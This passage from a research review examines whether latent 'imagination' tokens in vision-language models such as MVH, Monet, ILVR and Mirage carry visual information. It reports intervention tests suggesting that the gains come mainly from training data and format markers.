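The model does well when given correct tokens and clearly depends on them. But it cannot generate them, and with its own tokens it does no better than the copy with pause tokens. The 86% also needs a caveat, because in the dataset's published example the helper image appears to be the second shape after the rotation, so a model with correct tokens mostly has to match a shape to an option.

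### Contents, markers and format

A latent block consists of tokens between a start marker and an end marker, and it has a length and a position in the answer. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) changed these features one at a time. They call the positions between the markers "slots".

They also built a model, MVH, that gives slot contents a better chance than earlier methods did. Half of its training targets summarize the whole image and its regions, and the other half capture the patches most relevant to the question. Its tokens vary with the input, with an average similarity across questions of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for Monet and ILVR. MVH was the most accurate of the latent methods they compared, averaging 69.7% on four tests of fine visual detail after reinforcement learning.

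Guo and colleagues tested MVH, ILVR and Monet, each at two stages of training, in four ways:

- **Changing the contents.** Replacing the slot contents with zeros, noise or a fixed vector moved average accuracy by at most 2.7 points.
- **Removing the image.** MVH scored 84.5% with the image and 22.8% without it. Giving the blind model the slot contents it had produced while the image was present raised it only to 27.6%.
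- **Swapping between questions.** With slot contents from a different question, the model gave that question's answer 5% to 13% of the time, less often than the 25% expected by chance. This held even when the two questions were about the same image.
- **Keeping only the markers.** Guo and colleagues picked out the questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and wrongly without them. With the two markers and nothing between them, the model still solved 78% to 100% of these in most MVH and ILVR settings.

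The other tests can miss changes in individual answers, since accuracy stays level if gains and losses cancel out. The swapping test addresses this weakness: a swapped token that carried information would shift the answer in a particular direction. The test without the image is weaker evidence because few questions qualified for it.

Some models depended heavily on the markers. Setting them to zero cut accuracy by 59 points for the first-stage MVH model and by 65 for first-stage ILVR. On V*, both models then kept opening latent blocks and never reached the answer. Monet and second-stage ILVR lost at most two points. Guo and colleagues link the difference to training. Models trained to match the encoder's vectors seem to use the markers as a switch into a visual mode, while Monet, which is trained to copy a teacher's hidden states, does not.

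In the late layers of MVH and ILVR, attention to the image is more narrowly focused at the latent positions than while the model writes its answer. Imposing this focused attention while the model answered had an effect, but not reliably a better one than focusing attention just as narrowly on a random part of the image.

### The same imagination in words

If the tokens carry so little information, descriptions in words might work as well. Li and colleagues tested this with CapImagine. They replaced each helper image in Monet's training data with a language model's description of what the image adds, such as the contents of an enlarged region or a highlighted value. They kept 17,000 good examples out of 125,000. The table compares CapImagine with Monet and with versions that have a single meaningless placeholder instead of the description.

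| Model | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite | BLINK jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model | 76.4% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 45.8% | 62.7% |
| Monet | 83.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| Placeholder, all data | 82.7% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| Placeholder, filtered data | 82.7% | 74.1% | 69.8% | 53.5% | 59.3% |
| CapImagine | 85.9% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 54.8% | 64.7% |

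CapImagine scored higher than Monet on every test here. Better training data does not explain the whole lead, because Monet did not improve when Li and colleagues retrained it on the filtered examples, and its V* score fell to 79.6%.

We can learn more about latent tokens from the placeholder rows than from CapImagine. A model with no latent tokens and no descriptions beat Monet or came within a point of it on all five tests. It used the same data as Monet but had no reinforcement learning. Descriptions added about three points (six questions) on V* and nothing on HRBench-4K. They added more on the jigsaws, where Monet had fallen well below its base model. Li and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from CapImagine's training, which may have inflated its scores slightly.

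CapImagine's answers do depend on the descriptions it writes. When another model altered the description to point to a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This test differs from the one on Monet because an altered description steers the model toward a wrong answer, whereas a fixed vector only removes information. Replacing each description with one from an unrelated question would be a fairer comparison.

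### Four explanations of the gains

Methods with latent tokens often score higher than their base models. There are four main possible explanations, and the experiments provide different evidence about each.

| Explanation | Test that isolates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation before the answer | Train with tokens that never had any content | Mull-Tokens without warm-up did worse than answers-only training. Mirage without its first stage beat written reasoning by five points |
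| Format cues | Keep the markers and remove the tokens | MVH and ILVR kept most of the answers that latent tokens had gained them |
| Better training data | Train on the same examples without latent tokens | A placeholder model roughly matched Monet |
| Visual content in the tokens | Swap in tokens from another image, or supply correct ones | Little change, except with masked images and the Tetris-like shapes |

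Extra computation may help in some cases, because a transformer does more processing when it has more positions, whatever they contain. But LVR and LanteRn lost at most about a point on VisCoT when their latent blocks were empty, so they did not need the extra steps at answer time.

Training data accounts for a good part of the gains. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the base model's average from 63.5% to 65.8%, and training MVH on the same data raised it to 67.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore explains roughly half of MVH's gain at that stage. Latent tokens gave no gain on the parking-lot puzzles in MentisOculi, where Mirage solved slightly fewer than its copy without them.

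The best evidence for visual content in latent tokens comes from Mull-Tokens, where a warm-up that included pictures scored two points higher than one on text alone. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Ray and colleagues discarded every solution that contained an image for the text warm-up, which left it with fewer worked solutions. The result also shows only that pictures helped during training. As with models that train on drawings and then answer in text, the benefit could come from the model's weights, with the tokens themselves contributing little. Replacing the tokens in Mull-Tokens at answer time would test this.

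### Attempts to make the tokens matter

Li and colleagues remain open to latent reasoning. They stress the "not yet" in their title and point out that a high-dimensional vector could in principle hold detail that language cannot. Other researchers are already trying to make answers depend on the latent tokens.

One possibility is that the tokens contain useful content that the model suppresses. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on such "silenced visual latents", which proposes optimizing the tokens while the model answers to recover their contribution. Replacement tests could not rule this out, because they measure whether a model uses the content, not whether it is there. Two other tests do look for the content: Guo and colleagues' experiment without the image, and a test in which Li and colleagues wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that Monet's tokens were meant to describe.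 Given the tokens without the image, Monet did worse than guessing from the question text, while with the image it reached about 77%. Thirty questions is a small sample, but neither test found much to recover.

Reinforcement learning could in theory reward tokens that lead to right answers. Ray and colleagues added it because a model can otherwise learn a shortcut straight from the question to the answer, but their average rose only from 53.9% to 54.0%. MVH shows that fixing the collapse is not enough either, because its tokens vary with the input and the answers still hardly depend on them.

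Changing the problems has worked better so far. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* recommends training on tasks whose helper images show the result of real visual work, such as rotating or folding an object or predicting a future state. It also suggests a simple check before training a latent model: if a copy with pause tokens does equally well, the model isn't learning to use its tokens from the helper images. Guo and colleagues add that a model with limited access to the image while it answers might have to rely on its slots more.

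### Few tests on planning

Nearly all of the intervention evidence comes from tests such as V*, HRBench and VisCoT, whose questions a model can answer by looking closely at one picture. Guo and colleagues list long-horizon planning among the uses their tests do not cover.

The rotated shapes come closer, but each involves only one transformation. STARE has sequences of transformations. On the two-dimensional ones, Monet scored 32.4%, below its base model's 38.4%, while CapImagine scored 43.2%. These accuracy scores don't show whether Monet used its tokens.

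The only clear case of an intervention on planning is Mirage's mazes, where the contents of the tokens made no difference. But Mirage usually produces a single block of four tokens for the whole route, on grids of at most 6 × 6 cells, so the tokens never have to track the state from move to move. A model that generated a new block after every move would be better to test. Yang and colleagues took a step in that direction by training a smaller, 3B version of Mirage with two helper images per problem, which raised its accuracy at following moves from 68% to 75%. The obvious next test is to replace one block with a block from a different position on the same board and see whether the next move changes to fit the new position.
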